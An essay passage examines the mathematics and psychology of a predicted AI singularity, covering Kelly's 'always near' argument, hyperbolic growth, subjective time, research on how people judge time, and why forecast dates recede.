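The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2006 that people at almost any time in history could have concluded that a singularity was imminent. His essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on his website The Technium, starts from how exponential growth looks on an ordinary chart. If a quantity doubles every year and its latest value reaches the top of the chart, the last year accounts for half the height of the curve and the last five years for 97%. The line looks flat for most of its length and shoots up just before the present. If the chart is redrawn ten years later, the old take-off is part of the flat stretch and an identical one appears at the new end, so the take-off point is always, in Kelly's words, "just about now".

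Kelly also used a chart of Kurzweil's, with logarithmic scales on both axes, that shows major events in natural and human history coming faster and faster. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the chart's straight line to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening at that moment. Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

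Kurzweil (2006) replied that May in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He said that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not a point of infinity. But he argued that the level the curve has reached matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings from 10 million to 80 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but had far greater consequences. He also called Drum's extension invalid, because one can extend such a straight line only when the time axis is linear.

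Kelly is right about the shape of an exponential, and Kurzweil doesn't really dispute it in his reply. He replaces the take-off with a threshold, which does have a date. A quantity that doubles every year reaches a thousand times its present level in about ten years, however anyone draws the chart. But it is hard to know which level will transform the world, and the curve doesn't show it.

Kelly's argument fails for hyperbolic growth. It relies on the growth rate g staying constant, so that nothing distinguishes one date from another. In hyperbolic growth, g rises and 1/g equals ε times the remaining time, so 1/g falls in a straight line over time and reaches zero at t*. Two people who measure it in different years therefore get the same end date. For the hyperbola in the first table of growth laws, where ε is 1, the growth rate is 20% per step at step 0, which leaves five steps. At step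 4 it is 100%, which leaves one step, so both measurements put the end date at step 5.

In theory, the same quantity also distinguishes hyperbolic from double-exponential growth. In double-exponential growth, 1/g falls by the same percentage in each period and never reaches zero. If 1/g falls from 10 years to 9 in the first year, then a year later it would be 8 on a hyperbola that ends in year ten and 8.1 on a double exponential that never ends. Growth would then be 12.5% a year on the hyperbola and 12.3% on the double exponential. Few measures of technical progress are precise enough to show that difference, so a chart may rule out Kelly's constant growth rate long before it can establish that an end date exists.

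### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

All of these calculations assume that AI systems keep improving rapidly for many doublings. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that this assumption lacks support. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, though he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level.

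Even exponential growth is often too slow to support claims of a singularity. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. Defenders of these claims therefore tend to assume faster growth. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers such growth implausible enough to need strong evidence. Evidence of fast growth today is not enough, because the growth has to last, and rapid growth often slows, as world population growth did.

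He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first, as when people fish a pond without restocking it. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into research.

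Ideas getting harder to find does not by itself rule out accelerating growth. Models of automated AI research already include this effect as β, and a blow-up can still follow if λ is larger than β. In the chip example, progress stayed exponential despite falling research productivity because research effort grew fast enough. The number of human researchers cannot keep growing like that indefinitely, but the number of AI researchers might, because better software is equivalent to having more of them.

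This reply shows that an explosion is possible, but it doesn't meet Thorstad's burden of proof. Meeting it would take good evidence that λ exceeds β in AI research and stays above it over many doublings. The estimates discussed earlier are too uncertain to provide that evidence.

However, even without a singularity, A grows a thousandfold in about 19 months in the example with a one-month minimum. The disagreement between sceptics and defenders is therefore about whether growth would slow within those ten doublings, not whether it would become infinite. Thorstad would also ask whether a thousandfold gain in software efficiency amounts to a thousandfold gain in intelligence, which cannot be determined from the economic models.

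### Slowing down near a transition

In early 2026 a reader told Kelly that his argument worked for smooth exponentials but missed phase transitions, in which the rules of a system change abruptly even though the underlying variable changes smoothly. Kelly agreed and admitted that he had conflated the two. Phase transitions matter here because some systems slow down as they approach one.

A stable system returns to its resting state after a small disturbance. Near a tipping point, the forces that pull it back weaken, so each recovery takes longer, and at the tipping point the system no longer recovers. Ecologists look for this effect, called critical slowing down, as a warning sign that a lake may suddenly turn murky.

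A short equation shows how it works:

dx/dt = μ + x²

Here x is the state of the system and μ (mu) is an outside condition, such as the amount of fertiliser running into the lake. When μ is negative, the system has a stable resting state at x = −√(−μ). A small disturbance shrinks at a rate of 2√(−μ), so the typical recovery time is 1/(2√(−μ)). That is 0.5 time units for μ = −1, 5 for μ = −0.01 and 50 for μ = −0.0001. The recovery time grows without limit as μ approaches zero, where the resting state disappears.

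When μ is positive, nothing holds x back any more. It rises continuously, but it moves very slowly near zero, where its speed is only μ. The blow-up condition gives the time for the whole journey from minus infinity to plus infinity:

∫ dx/(μ + x²) = π/√μ

For μ = 0.01, the journey takes 31.4 time units. Of these, x spends 29.4 between −1 and 1, and it reaches infinity about one unit after passing 1.

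Projecting this process's current speed forward gives a badly misleading estimate of the time until x = 1. The table compares that estimate with the true time left, again for μ = 0.01.

| x | Speed | Time left at the current speed | True time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.01 | 2.0 | 29.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.26 | 5.8 | 28.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.02 | 55 | 22.6 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 14.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 45 | 6.9 |
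| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

From x = −1 to x = 0, the projected time left rises from 2 units to 100, while the true time left halves. A process can therefore slow down for about half of its course and still end in a blow-up.

This equation shows what is possible and is not evidence about AI. It doesn't come from any model of AI research, and to apply it someone would have to say what x and μ stand for and how to measure them. A slow period in AI progress would not indicate a coming blow-up either, because an x that starts at −1 slows down in almost the same way whether μ is 0.0001 or −0.0001. With the positive value, x slowly passes zero and eventually goes to infinity, but with the negative value it stops permanently just below zero.

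## Measuring time by progress or thought instead of by days

In a model with a finite blow-up date, infinitely many doublings still lie ahead however close that date is. The claim that ever more progress fits into the time left is therefore true in these models, but it doesn't follow that anyone would experience that time as endless.

### The progress count

The progress count is the number of doublings since some starting date. Each doubling cuts the remaining calendar time to 2^(−ε) of what it was, so if T is the time left at the start, then after n doublings

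t* − t = T·2^(−ε·n)

Solving for n gives

n = (1/ε)·log₂(T/(t* − t))

The number of doublings grows like the logarithm of 1/(t* − t), so it grows without limit as t approaches t*. Cutting the remaining time to a tenth takes log₂(10)/ε doublings, whether it falls from ten months to one or from ten seconds to one. In the earlier 19-month example, where ε is 0.39, that is about 8.5 doublings.

| Calendar time left | Doublings so far | Level of A, relative to the start |
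|---|---|---|
| 19 months | 0 | 1 |
| 1 month | 10.9 | about 1,900 |
| 1 day | 23.5 | about 12 million |
| 1 hour | 35.3 | about 42 billion |
| 1 second | 65.6 | about 5.5 × 10^19 |

The first eleven doublings take eighteen months, and the next twelve or thirteen fit into four weeks.

On this measure, hyperbolic growth becomes ordinary exponential growth, because A doubles once per unit by definition. In their random version of the model, Li and colleagues similarly measure time in "ideas", meaning separate improvements to the software. The series of ideas has no end, and an end date appears only when they convert ideas back into months, because the average wait for the next idea keeps getting shorter.

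Even so, the number of doublings left is infinite at every moment before t*, so it does not grow. The number left before any finite milestone falls by one with each doubling. For example, a 1,024-fold gain is ten doublings away at the start and five away after five doublings.

The infinity also depends on the choice of unit. As A rises to infinity, A^(−ε) falls linearly to zero. If each fall of 1% of its starting value counts as one step of progress, there are exactly 100 steps before t*, each lasting about six days.

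The philosopher Daniel Linford (2023), in *On the Boundary of the Cosmos*, explains why such relabelling is possible. The function 2 − 1/x turns the numbers above 0, up to and including 1, into all the numbers up to and including 1, negative numbers included, while keeping them in order and leaving no gaps. Without a rule for measuring length, we cannot tell which of the two sets is finite and which is infinite. This works only because the first set excludes 0, just as a growth curve has no value at t*.

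### Yudkowsky's subjective years

The amount of thinking done is a more natural unit of experienced time than doublings of software quality. In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), a later version of a 1996 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what happens to a two-year doubling of computing speed once AIs running on those computers do the research. In the opening lines, reproduced in Papworth's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), "every two years" becomes "every two years of work" and then every two subjective years of work.

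A subjective year is as much thinking as a person does in a year. The first two subjective years of research take two calendar years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take only one calendar year, and so on. As in Solomonoff's example, the calendar intervals add up to four years. But each of them contains two subjective years, so the machines' own total has no limit. (If their speed rises smoothly instead of jumping at the end of each interval, the calendar total is 2.9 years.)

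At the start of each interval, multiplying the calendar time left by the machines' current speed gives four subjective years. After two subjective years of work, the result is four again. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for randomly timed improvements. Measured in units of the current average wait for an improvement, the time left has the same probability distribution at every moment, with a standard deviation of about 37% of its average in their version of the 19-month example. This is probably as close as a model with fixed parameters comes to an end date that always stays equally far away, and the distance stays constant only because the unit of measurement shrinks.

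The subjective time, though endless, also builds up slowly compared with the machines' speed. After 30 doublings, the machines run about a billion times as fast as at the start and about a tenth of a second is left before the singularity, but only 60 subjective years have passed. Reaching 1,000 subjective years would take 500 doublings and a speed about 10^150 times the original.

Even with a speed limit, the machines could experience vast amounts of subjective time without a singularity, as long as their minds are very fast. If they stop speeding up after 20 doublings, at about a million times their original speed, 44 subjective years will have passed when the four calendar years are over. Every calendar year after that contains about a million subjective years.

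Yudkowsky's series assumes that research speeds up exactly as much as computers do. At a million times human speed, a subjective year lasts about 32 seconds. A chip-making process that takes a month would last about 83,000 subjective years, and a light signal would need more than five subjective hours to cross the Atlantic. Unless manufacturing and experiments speed up too, the machines would spend nearly all their subjective time waiting.

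*Sustained Strong Recursion* returns to the link between faster computers and faster research, asking how much chip progress would slow if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998. Yudkowsky thought it would not fall to anywhere near its 1998 rate. That seems right, since the engineers would still think as fast and know what they know now. The series depends on the researchers themselves speeding up, not just their tools. Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", including the essay that contains the series, although its arithmetic still holds.

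### Misner's infinitely old universe

The best case for counting events instead of seconds comes from cosmology. In 1969 the physicist Charles Misner proposed a model called the mixmaster universe. *"All that matter ... in one Big Bang ...," & other cosmological singularities* (2018) describes this universe as expanding in some directions while contracting in others, with the directions changing repeatedly. The universe lasts a finite time from its big bang to its big crunch. *Orbit Space Curvature as a Source of Mass in Quantum Gauge Theory* (2018) reports that it goes through infinitely many of these changes in that time. Misner argued that such a universe is infinitely old in a meaningful sense, because infinitely many things have happened since it began.

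His reason was that a second is also a count of events, such as the vibrations of an atom, and no clock is small and sturdy enough to have worked since the beginning of the universe. To state the universe's age in seconds, a physicist has to imagine an endless series of ever smaller and tougher clocks, convert the ticks of each into fractions of a second and add them up. The number of ticks is infinite, but the total in seconds is finite because later clocks in the series contribute so little.

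Kragh (2017), in *Cosmology and the Origin of the Universe*, explains that replacing time with its logarithm moves the big bang from zero to minus infinity, so that on the new scale the universe never began. Edward Arthur Milne discussed two such time scales in the 1930s, and the physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond later argued that a finite age in numbers does not rule out "conceptual infiniteness". Kragh reports that most physicists regard the change of scale as a formal trick. Misner's count is a better argument and less open to that complaint, because its units are physical events in the model.

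Almost all of those events would happen at times that present-day physics cannot describe. *The Shape of Bouncing Universes* (2017) estimates that fewer than ten oscillations would fit between the Planck time, about 10^−43 seconds after the start, and today. The infinitely many others would have to come before the Planck time, when general relativity probably no longer applies. The paper's own model adds a field that makes the universe bounce at a finite size, which removes the endless oscillations. Infinitely many doublings would also need similarly tiny intervals. In the 19-month example, about 434 doublings have happened when one Planck time is left, and A has grown by a factor of more than 10^130.

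The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler argued that if the universe eventually collapsed, living things could use energy from the uneven collapse to think faster and faster. They could complete infinitely many thoughts before the end, which he called the Omega Point, and so have endless subjective time in a finite number of years. This requires both a collapse and thinking that can speed up without limit. Kragh recounts that observations in the late 1990s showed that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and dark energy is set to dominate even more in future. Tipler went on defending a final collapse, but few physicists accept his theory.

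Misner's reason for distrusting seconds does not apply to AI. An ordinary clock at an AI company keeps working as t* approaches, so nobody has to reconstruct the final month from a series of ever smaller clocks. One can still count doublings, but that does not replace counting days. Linford points out that two measures can consistently give different distances between the same two points, such as 0.2 and 0.24. He also describes possible universes that have a beginning but that some observers inside them would find infinitely old.

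### Would the singularity ever arrive in experience?

The step from infinitely many doublings to endless experience needs another premise:

1. At every moment before t*, infinitely many doublings remain.
2. Each doubling adds at least some fixed amount of experienced time.
3. Experienced time before t* is therefore unlimited, so nobody ever experiences the singularity's arrival.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is true in any model with a positive ε, though not in a real system that reaches a ceiling. The premises do not support the stronger conclusion that t* itself can never come because infinitely many things must happen first. Kragh recounts that the thirteenth-century theologian Bonaventure used similar reasoning about the past. Bonaventure argued that if the world had always existed, the heavens would have had to complete infinitely many revolutions before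 the present, so the present could never have arrived. Even if his argument is sound, it does not apply to t*, because revolutions of the heavens take roughly equal times, whereas the doublings get shorter fast enough for all of them to fit into 19 months.

Whether the second premise holds depends on who is having the experience. A machine that starts at human thinking speed and speeds up as some power of A has unlimited subjective time before t* only if that power is at least ε. The table applies this to the 19-month example.

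| Thinking speed rises as | Subjective time when one month is left | When one day is left | In total before t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| A^0.3 | 3.4 years | 5.3 years | 6.9 years |
| A^0.39 | 4.7 years | 10.1 years | unlimited |
| A | about 100 years | about 21,000 years | unlimited |

A machine's thinking could therefore speed up without limit and still total less than seven subjective years before the end. If the power is exactly 0.39, each doubling adds the same amount, about five subjective months. Yudkowsky's series is also a borderline case of this kind, since its power and ε are both 1.

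Growth models of AI research don't determine which row is right, because companies could use better AI software to run more copies instead of faster ones. A thousand copies working at human speed for 19 months would do almost 1,600 years of thinking, but each copy would do only 19 months of it. More capable systems also aren't always faster. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, produced text more slowly than its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5. Counting thoughts can't show whether any of these systems experience time at all.

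A person's thinking speed is fixed, so a person experiences the 19 months as 19 months. About 28 doublings have happened by the time eight hours are left, and someone who slept through those eight hours would miss the infinitely many that remain. Preparing for the event doesn't get faster either. Li and colleagues consider a response that takes twelve months and must be ready in time with 95% probability. They calculate that, if improvements come at random times, the response has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.59 months. The example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day would be too late to meet that standard.

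Someone who follows AI news closely also thinks at a fixed speed, but might judge the length of a period by how much changed in it. More doublings happen between one month and one day before t* than in the preceding eighteen months, so this reader could reasonably say that more progress happened in those last weeks. The reader still takes in news at the same rate, however. Ten articles a day comes to about 5,800 over the 19 months, with the later articles covering bigger jumps. Whether the last weeks also feel longer is a question for psychology.

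### The black-hole comparison

Writers on the Singularity often compare it to a black hole. The first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* likens the Singularity's effect on human life to the way a black hole changes matter and energy as they accelerate towards its event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. GreaterWrong's reference page *Singularity* associates an "Event Horizon" school of thought with Vinge. In that use, the horizon is a limit on what people can foresee. The comparison can also seem to support a claim about time, because time behaves strangely near a black hole.

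Suppose a clock falls towards a black hole. A distant observer receives its ticks further and further apart and never sees it reach the horizon. Its light also grows redder and dimmer until nobody could detect it. By its own reading, the clock crosses the horizon in a finite time and keeps ticking normally. *No Way Back* (Lewis and Kwan, 2007) explains that a person falling with the clock would also reach the central singularity in a finite time, whatever they did, and examines how long rockets could postpone this. Inside the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has about four million times the Sun's mass, a person could put off reaching the singularity for at most about a minute after crossing the horizon.

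The mathematics is closely related to that of the progress count. Near the horizon, the distant observer's time grows like the logarithm of 1/t, where t is the time left on the falling clock before it crosses. A finite time on the falling clock therefore corresponds to an infinite time for the distant observer, just as 19 months on the calendar correspond to infinitely many doublings.

In this comparison, the distant observer corresponds to a machine whose thinking speeds up enough to give it unlimited subjective time. Each day would take the machine more subjective time than the last, so in its experience t* would never come. The calendar corresponds to the falling clock. People live by the calendar, so they correspond to the falling observer, who arrives in finite time. Time would not feel slower to people near the singularity, just as it does not feel slow to a person falling into a black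 hole. Expecting time to slow down for people because it slows down near a black hole reverses the roles in the comparison.

The physics of black holes does not carry over to AI. Gravity makes a clock falling into a black hole run differently from a distant one. A clock beside a fast machine and a clock beside a person show the same time, and only the amount of thinking per second differs. A falling clock also keeps running after it crosses the horizon, and standard physics describes what happens there. The growth equation has no values for dates after t*, which is a failure of the equation and not evidence of a hidden region beyond. Finally, someone who has crossed the horizon cannot escape, but no comparable law forces AI development to continue to t*. Growth would slow, for example, if companies stopped training new systems.

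## Why time can feel slower while change speeds up

Some people who follow AI say that a month of news feels like a year, while others say that the change is hard to notice from the inside. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the second view in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that the takeoff had started and that digital superintelligence was close, but that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He noted that people still died of disease and that few spent the whole day talking to AI.

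In *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, McKay attributed the calm to adoption, which moves far more slowly than the technology. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi objected to Altman's reassuring tone because he thinks things will go badly by default. Altman could be wrong about the outcome and still be right about how the change feels. In July 2026, after the breach at the AI company Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) quoted Altman as saying he was thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

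The same events could produce both impressions. In over a century of research on how people judge time, psychologists have found that an interval can seem short while it passes but long in retrospect.

### Judging time as it passes and afterwards

A person's estimate of an interval depends partly on whether they know beforehand that they will have to make one. *Mapping the neural basis of the perception of “flow of time”* (2026) gives two everyday examples. Someone waiting three minutes for instant noodles makes a prospective judgement, because they know in advance that the time matters and can attend to it. Someone who wonders after a meeting how long it lasted makes a retrospective judgement, because they were not attending to the time.

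Attention is the usual explanation for prospective judgements. In one model, an internal pacemaker sends out regular pulses, and attention to time opens a gate that lets them through to a counter. A demanding task draws attention away from time, so fewer pulses get through and the interval seems shorter.

When people judge in retrospect how long an interval lasted, they have no count to consult and must rebuild the interval from memory. Theories differ on whether they use the amount of information they stored, the number of changes they remember, or how far events divided the interval into separate parts. In all of these theories, a fuller memory makes the interval seem longer.

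A card-sorting experiment from 1976 shows why psychologists suspected two different processes. Participants sorted playing cards for 42 seconds by a rule that required either no choice or a choice among two or four options. Those who knew they would have to estimate the time gave shorter estimates when the rule was harder, but difficulty made no difference to the estimates of those who didn't know. In a later experiment, doing several kinds of task lengthened the remembered interval but not the experienced one.

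"Time is going slowly" is a third kind of judgement, about how fast time seems to pass. *Judgment of duration and passage of time in prospective and retrospective conditions* (2022) supports the view that people base this judgement on how they feel and what they are doing. They can therefore call an afternoon slow without overestimating how many hours it lasted. Someone who says that time has slowed down before the singularity may be making any of the three judgements.

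### The effect of mental effort

*Prospective and retrospective duration judgments* (Block and Zakay, 1997) pooled 20 experiments in which each person made only one judgement. Prospective judgements were 16% longer on average than retrospective ones, or about a third of a standard deviation. Both tended to be shorter than the real time. Prospective estimates were 94% of the true duration for easy tasks and 73% for difficult ones. Retrospective estimates were 94% for complex material and 75% for simple material, but the number of items shown made no clear difference to them.

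A larger review by Block, Hancock and Zakay (2010), *How cognitive load affects duration judgments*, covered 117 experiments that varied mental effort. The table gives the average effect of more effort on judged duration, in standard deviations.

| Type of judgement | Results pooled | Effect of more effort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective | 90 | −0.46 | −0.55 to −0.37 |
| Retrospective | 32 | +0.26 | +0.03 to +0.49 |
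| Retrospective, few or no interruptions | 26 | +0.03 | −0.15 to +0.25 |
| Retrospective, many interruptions or striking events | 7 | +1.29 | +0.73 to +1.86 |

Effort makes an interval seem shorter as it passes and longer in memory. The lengthening in memory seems to depend on events that break the interval up, but only seven results support that, and they vary widely.

A more recent study, *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* (Nicolaï, Chaumon and van Wassenhove, 2024), did not find the opposite effects. It used online data from 1,100 people tested during the first Covid-19 lockdown and 199 tested outside lockdown. Participants watched letters appear one at a time for 45 or 90 seconds. In the easy version they said whether each letter matched the previous one, and in the hard version whether it matched the one three places back. The question about time surprised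 participants after the first sequence, but they expected it after every later one.

After exclusions, the analysis covered 994 retrospective estimates of duration and more than 14,000 prospective ones. The harder task did not shorten one kind of estimate and lengthen the other. In a simple statistical model, it changed estimates by only about 2% of the true duration.

The retrospective result fits the table better than it first appears to. A steady stream of letters contains no striking events, and the earlier review also found almost no effect when there were no such events. The prospective result is harder to explain, because the effect of difficulty on prospective judgements had been better established than its effect on retrospective ones. This effect may be smaller outside the laboratory or for this particular task.

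Nicolaï and colleagues also asked how fast time had seemed to pass. The odds of participants calling it slow were about four times as high when they knew the question was coming. But the surprise question always came first, so boredom with a repetitive task could explain some of this difference. People who estimated longer durations also tended to say that time had passed slowly, which suggests that judgements of speed and duration are distinct but related.

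### Waiting, falling and lockdown

Cahoon and Edmonds (1980), in *The watched pot still won’t boil*, tested the proverb with a real pot of water on a hot plate. They asked one of two groups to signal when the water began to boil. Both groups estimated an interval of 240 seconds, and the group waiting for the water to boil gave significantly longer estimates. Block, George and Reed published another watched-pot study the same year, which Block and colleagues cite for the idea that time seems slow when a task demands little attention.

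Waiting for something unpleasant has less consistent effects. *Opposing Subjective Temporal Experiences in Response to Unpredictable and Predictable Fear-Relevant Stimuli* (2018) describes an early experiment in which people tended to overestimate intervals that ended in an electric shock. The design could not separate the effect of expecting the shock from the effect of receiving it. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* (2020) reports three studies in which anxious participants instead underestimated intervals. Perhaps worry, like a difficult task, draws attention away from time. If so, someone who dreads an AI milestone could experience the wait differently from someone who is impatient for it.

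People who survive accidents often say that everything happened in slow motion. In the best-known experiment on fear, reported in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested this by having participants fall 31 metres into a net. The researchers reasoned that if time literally slowed down, people would see more detail per second, as in slow-motion film. Participants wore a wrist display that alternated rapidly between a number and its negative image. Above a certain speed, the two images blend and the number becomes unreadable. The researchers found this limit for each person on the ground, then set the display slightly faster for the fall.

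Seven participants used a stopwatch to reproduce the length of the fall. They remembered their own fall as lasting 2.96 seconds, 36% longer than the 2.17 seconds they had estimated after watching someone else fall and imagining the experience. The fall actually lasted 2.49 seconds. If perception had sped up by 36%, participants should have scored about 79% on reading the digits, but they did no better than a control group that stayed on the ground.

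Only seven people took part, and all of them imagined the fall before remembering it, so the order could have affected their estimates. The digit test result counts against the idea that fear gave participants extra time to perceive things. Stetson and colleagues suggest that frightening events leave richer memories, which people later mistake for a longer duration. Strong emotion may not always make an event seem longer. *The mind's clock in sport* (2026) describes a study of novice skydivers in which the more frightened ones judged the jump longer and the more excited ones judged it shorter.

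Lockdowns changed people's lives for months, which makes them a closer match to the experience of following AI. In the online letter task, average estimates during lockdown differed from those in the control group by about 15% of the true duration. However, the control group was a different set of people from a different mix of countries. The task also measured how people judged a minute or so of letters, not whether the weeks of lockdown felt long.

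*Beyond lifespan and healthspan* (2026) concludes that people judge the length of weeks and months mostly by reconstructing it from what they can remember. A period tends to seem shorter when they recall few distinct episodes from it. This supports the memory account at roughly the right timescale, but effects measured over seconds and minutes may not be the same size over longer periods. *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* (2025) cites one study in which people overestimated intervals under 15 minutes and underestimated those between 15 and 90 minutes. A study of working time found the reverse pattern. Compared with their diaries, people who estimated fewer than 25 hours a week guessed too low, and people who estimated more guessed too high.

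### Judging intervals that lie ahead

There is less evidence about how people judge future time, such as the time left before a singularity. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2014) note in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* that people often misjudge both how long tasks will take and how long they took, but predicting a task's length is different from sensing how far off a year such as 2030 is.

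In experiments on past intervals, longer durations seem compressed. Block and Zakay found four experiments that measured how estimates grow with real time. The estimates rose as a power of the real duration, with an average exponent of 0.74 for prospective judgements and 0.39 for retrospective ones. (The latter is unrelated to the growth exponent of 0.39 used earlier.) Doubling the real interval made it seem about 1.67 times as long in prospective judgements and only 1.31 times as long in retrospective ones.

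Suppose that people compress the future in a similar way, with an exponent of 0.5 for easy arithmetic. An event four years away then feels twice as far off as an event one year away. After the first year, a quarter of the wait is over, but the felt distance has fallen by only 13%. The last year removes half of the original felt distance. The event would seem to hardly get closer for years and then to arrive suddenly, although it approached at a constant rate. The experiments do not establish that people judge future years this way, so this is only a possible explanation for the impression.

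Expectations may also affect how long a wait seems. *The return trip effect* (van de Ven, van Rijswijk and Roy, 2011) confirmed that a return journey often seems shorter than an equally long outward one. The effect appeared on a bus trip, on a bicycle trip and among people watching a video of someone else travelling. It also appeared when travellers returned by a different route of the same length, so knowing the road cannot be the whole explanation. Travellers may expect the outward trip to be quicker than it is and then correct their expectations for the way back. A first wait for a major AI system could seem longer than later ones for the same reason.

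### Predictions for people who follow AI

No published study appears to have measured these impressions in people who follow AI. Applying the experiments to this group therefore means extrapolating, mostly from other people doing dull tasks for a minute or two.

Someone absorbed in reading about new models has little attention left for tracking time, so the days should pass quickly. But if they remember many distinct episodes, those weeks should feel long in retrospect. They can therefore honestly say both that the month flew by and that its start feels like ages ago.

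How long a period feels in retrospect probably depends more on how different its events are than on how many there are. A reader may remember ten models that each score slightly higher than the last as a single development, while one event that changes their plans can divide the year into before and after. If each doubling came faster but seemed much like the one before, a period with more progress could therefore seem shorter in retrospect.

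Waiting should feel slow when a person has little to do except check whether something has happened. This fits the hours before an announced launch better than the years before a forecast milestone, since nobody attends to the time for years on end. *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* reports a similar problem with programming students, whose assignments were so long that their time estimates were treated as closer to retrospective judgements. This was despite the students knowing in advance, for most assignments, that they would have to estimate how long the work took. Even in the laboratory, the effect of mental effort on prospective judgements disappeared when participants gave their estimate after a delay of many seconds or several minutes.

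Adaptation could explain why a large change seems ordinary. People who judge each new system against the ones they already know notice the latest improvement rather than the total since they started. If a quantity doubles every 4.5 months and people compare it with its level six months earlier, they always see the same 2.5-fold improvement, however large the quantity has become.

This works only for exponential growth. In the earlier 19-month example, a person who compared software quality with its level a month before would see a gain of 15% in the first month. They would see 31% in the month that begins with ten months left, and 183% in the month that begins with three left. To find the change equally ordinary throughout, they would have to get used to new systems faster and faster. Adaptation can hide how high a curve has risen, but it is much less able to hide acceleration. (Software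 quality in the model is also not the same thing as what a user notices.)

The calm that Altman described could also have arisen without adaptation. If most people's work and health had hardly changed by June 2025, they were right to find little strange, as McKay suggests. Comparing people who follow AI every day with people who return to it after a year away could help separate the two explanations. If adaptation is the cause, the returning group should find the latest systems much stranger, whereas if slow adoption is the cause, both groups should find their daily lives about equally unchanged.

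### From "it feels slower" to "it is further off"

Suppose a milestone is 12 months away and the next month feels 36% longer than usual, the figure from the fall experiment. At the end of that month, 11 months remain. A person who counted felt time would think 1.36 months had passed and 10.64 remained, and so would underestimate the time left.

To get the opposite result, the person has to apply the stretching to the months still to come. If those also feel 36% longer, the remaining 11 months will feel like 15. The wait then seems to have grown from 12 months to 15, but only because the 12 are calendar months and the 15 are felt months. Measured in felt months throughout, the wait has shrunk from 16.3 to 15. The change of unit doesn't affect the expected date, just as counting in doublings instead of days doesn't.

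A month may feel long to someone because it contained many important advances, or because they read more news than usual, were frightened by it or had just taken up the subject. Only the advances would be a reason to expect the milestone sooner, because they could mean that progress has sped up. To tell these causes apart, the person would need a record of what AI systems could do at the start and end of the month, and they could then judge progress from that record without relying on the feeling.

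The feeling of slowness while waiting can also lead people to mistake their own impatience for a delay in the technology. Someone who thinks five minutes have passed when only four have will conclude that a pot of water is taking too long to boil. A clock corrects this mistake because people know roughly how long water takes. With an AI milestone, the calendar shows how much time has passed, but nobody knows how long it should have taken, so the mistake may go uncorrected.

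## Why forecast dates can recede

A forecast date can move later even if AI progress never slows and the forecaster has made no mistake. Each day that passes without the event rules out one possible date and leaves only later ones. How far the forecast date moves depends on how the forecaster initially spread the probability over the years.

### Three forecasts of ten years

If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened before, the expected wait (the average over all possible outcomes) is 1/0.1 = 10 years. After five years without the event, next year's chance is still 10%, so the expected wait is still 10 years. A forecaster who named 2036 in 2026 should therefore name 2041 in 2031.

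Platt complained that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claims for thirty years. If the chance of the event had been 1 in 30 in each of those years, "thirty years from now" would have been the correct expected wait every time, and there would still have been a 36% chance of it not happening in all that time.

Few forecasters know the yearly chance, though. Suppose one of them thinks it is either 50% or 5%, with equal probability. The expected waits are 2 and 20 years, which average 11. If three years then pass without the event, the forecaster raises the probability of the 5% figure to 87%, because such a gap is much more likely at that chance. The expected wait from that point is 17.7 years, even though the yearly chance itself has not changed.

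With a wider range of possible rates, the expected wait can keep growing without limit. The standard example is a Pareto curve, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Let the probability of still waiting after t years be

S(t) = (10/(10 + t))²

The expected wait still to come at time t is the area under this curve beyond t, divided by S(t):

(100/(10 + t)) / (100/(10 + t)²) = 10 + t

The expected remaining wait is 10 years at the start, 15 after five years without the event, and 20 after ten. Statisticians call such a curve heavy-tailed because very long waits have a sizeable probability. The chance of waiting more than 90 years is 1%, compared with about 1 in 13,000 for an event with a constant 10% chance each year.

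The table compares these two forecasts with a third, in which the event is certain to happen within 20 years and equally likely at any time in that period. Each entry gives the expected remaining wait, with the forecast date in brackets.

| Years already waited | Certain within 20 years | Constant 10% a year | Pareto curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (year 10) | 10 (year 10) | 10 (year 10) |
| 5 | 7.5 (year 12.5) | 10 (year 15) | 15 (year 20) |
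| 10 | 5 (year 15) | 10 (year 20) | 20 (year 30) |
| 15 | 2.5 (year 17.5) | 10 (year 25) | 25 (year 40) |

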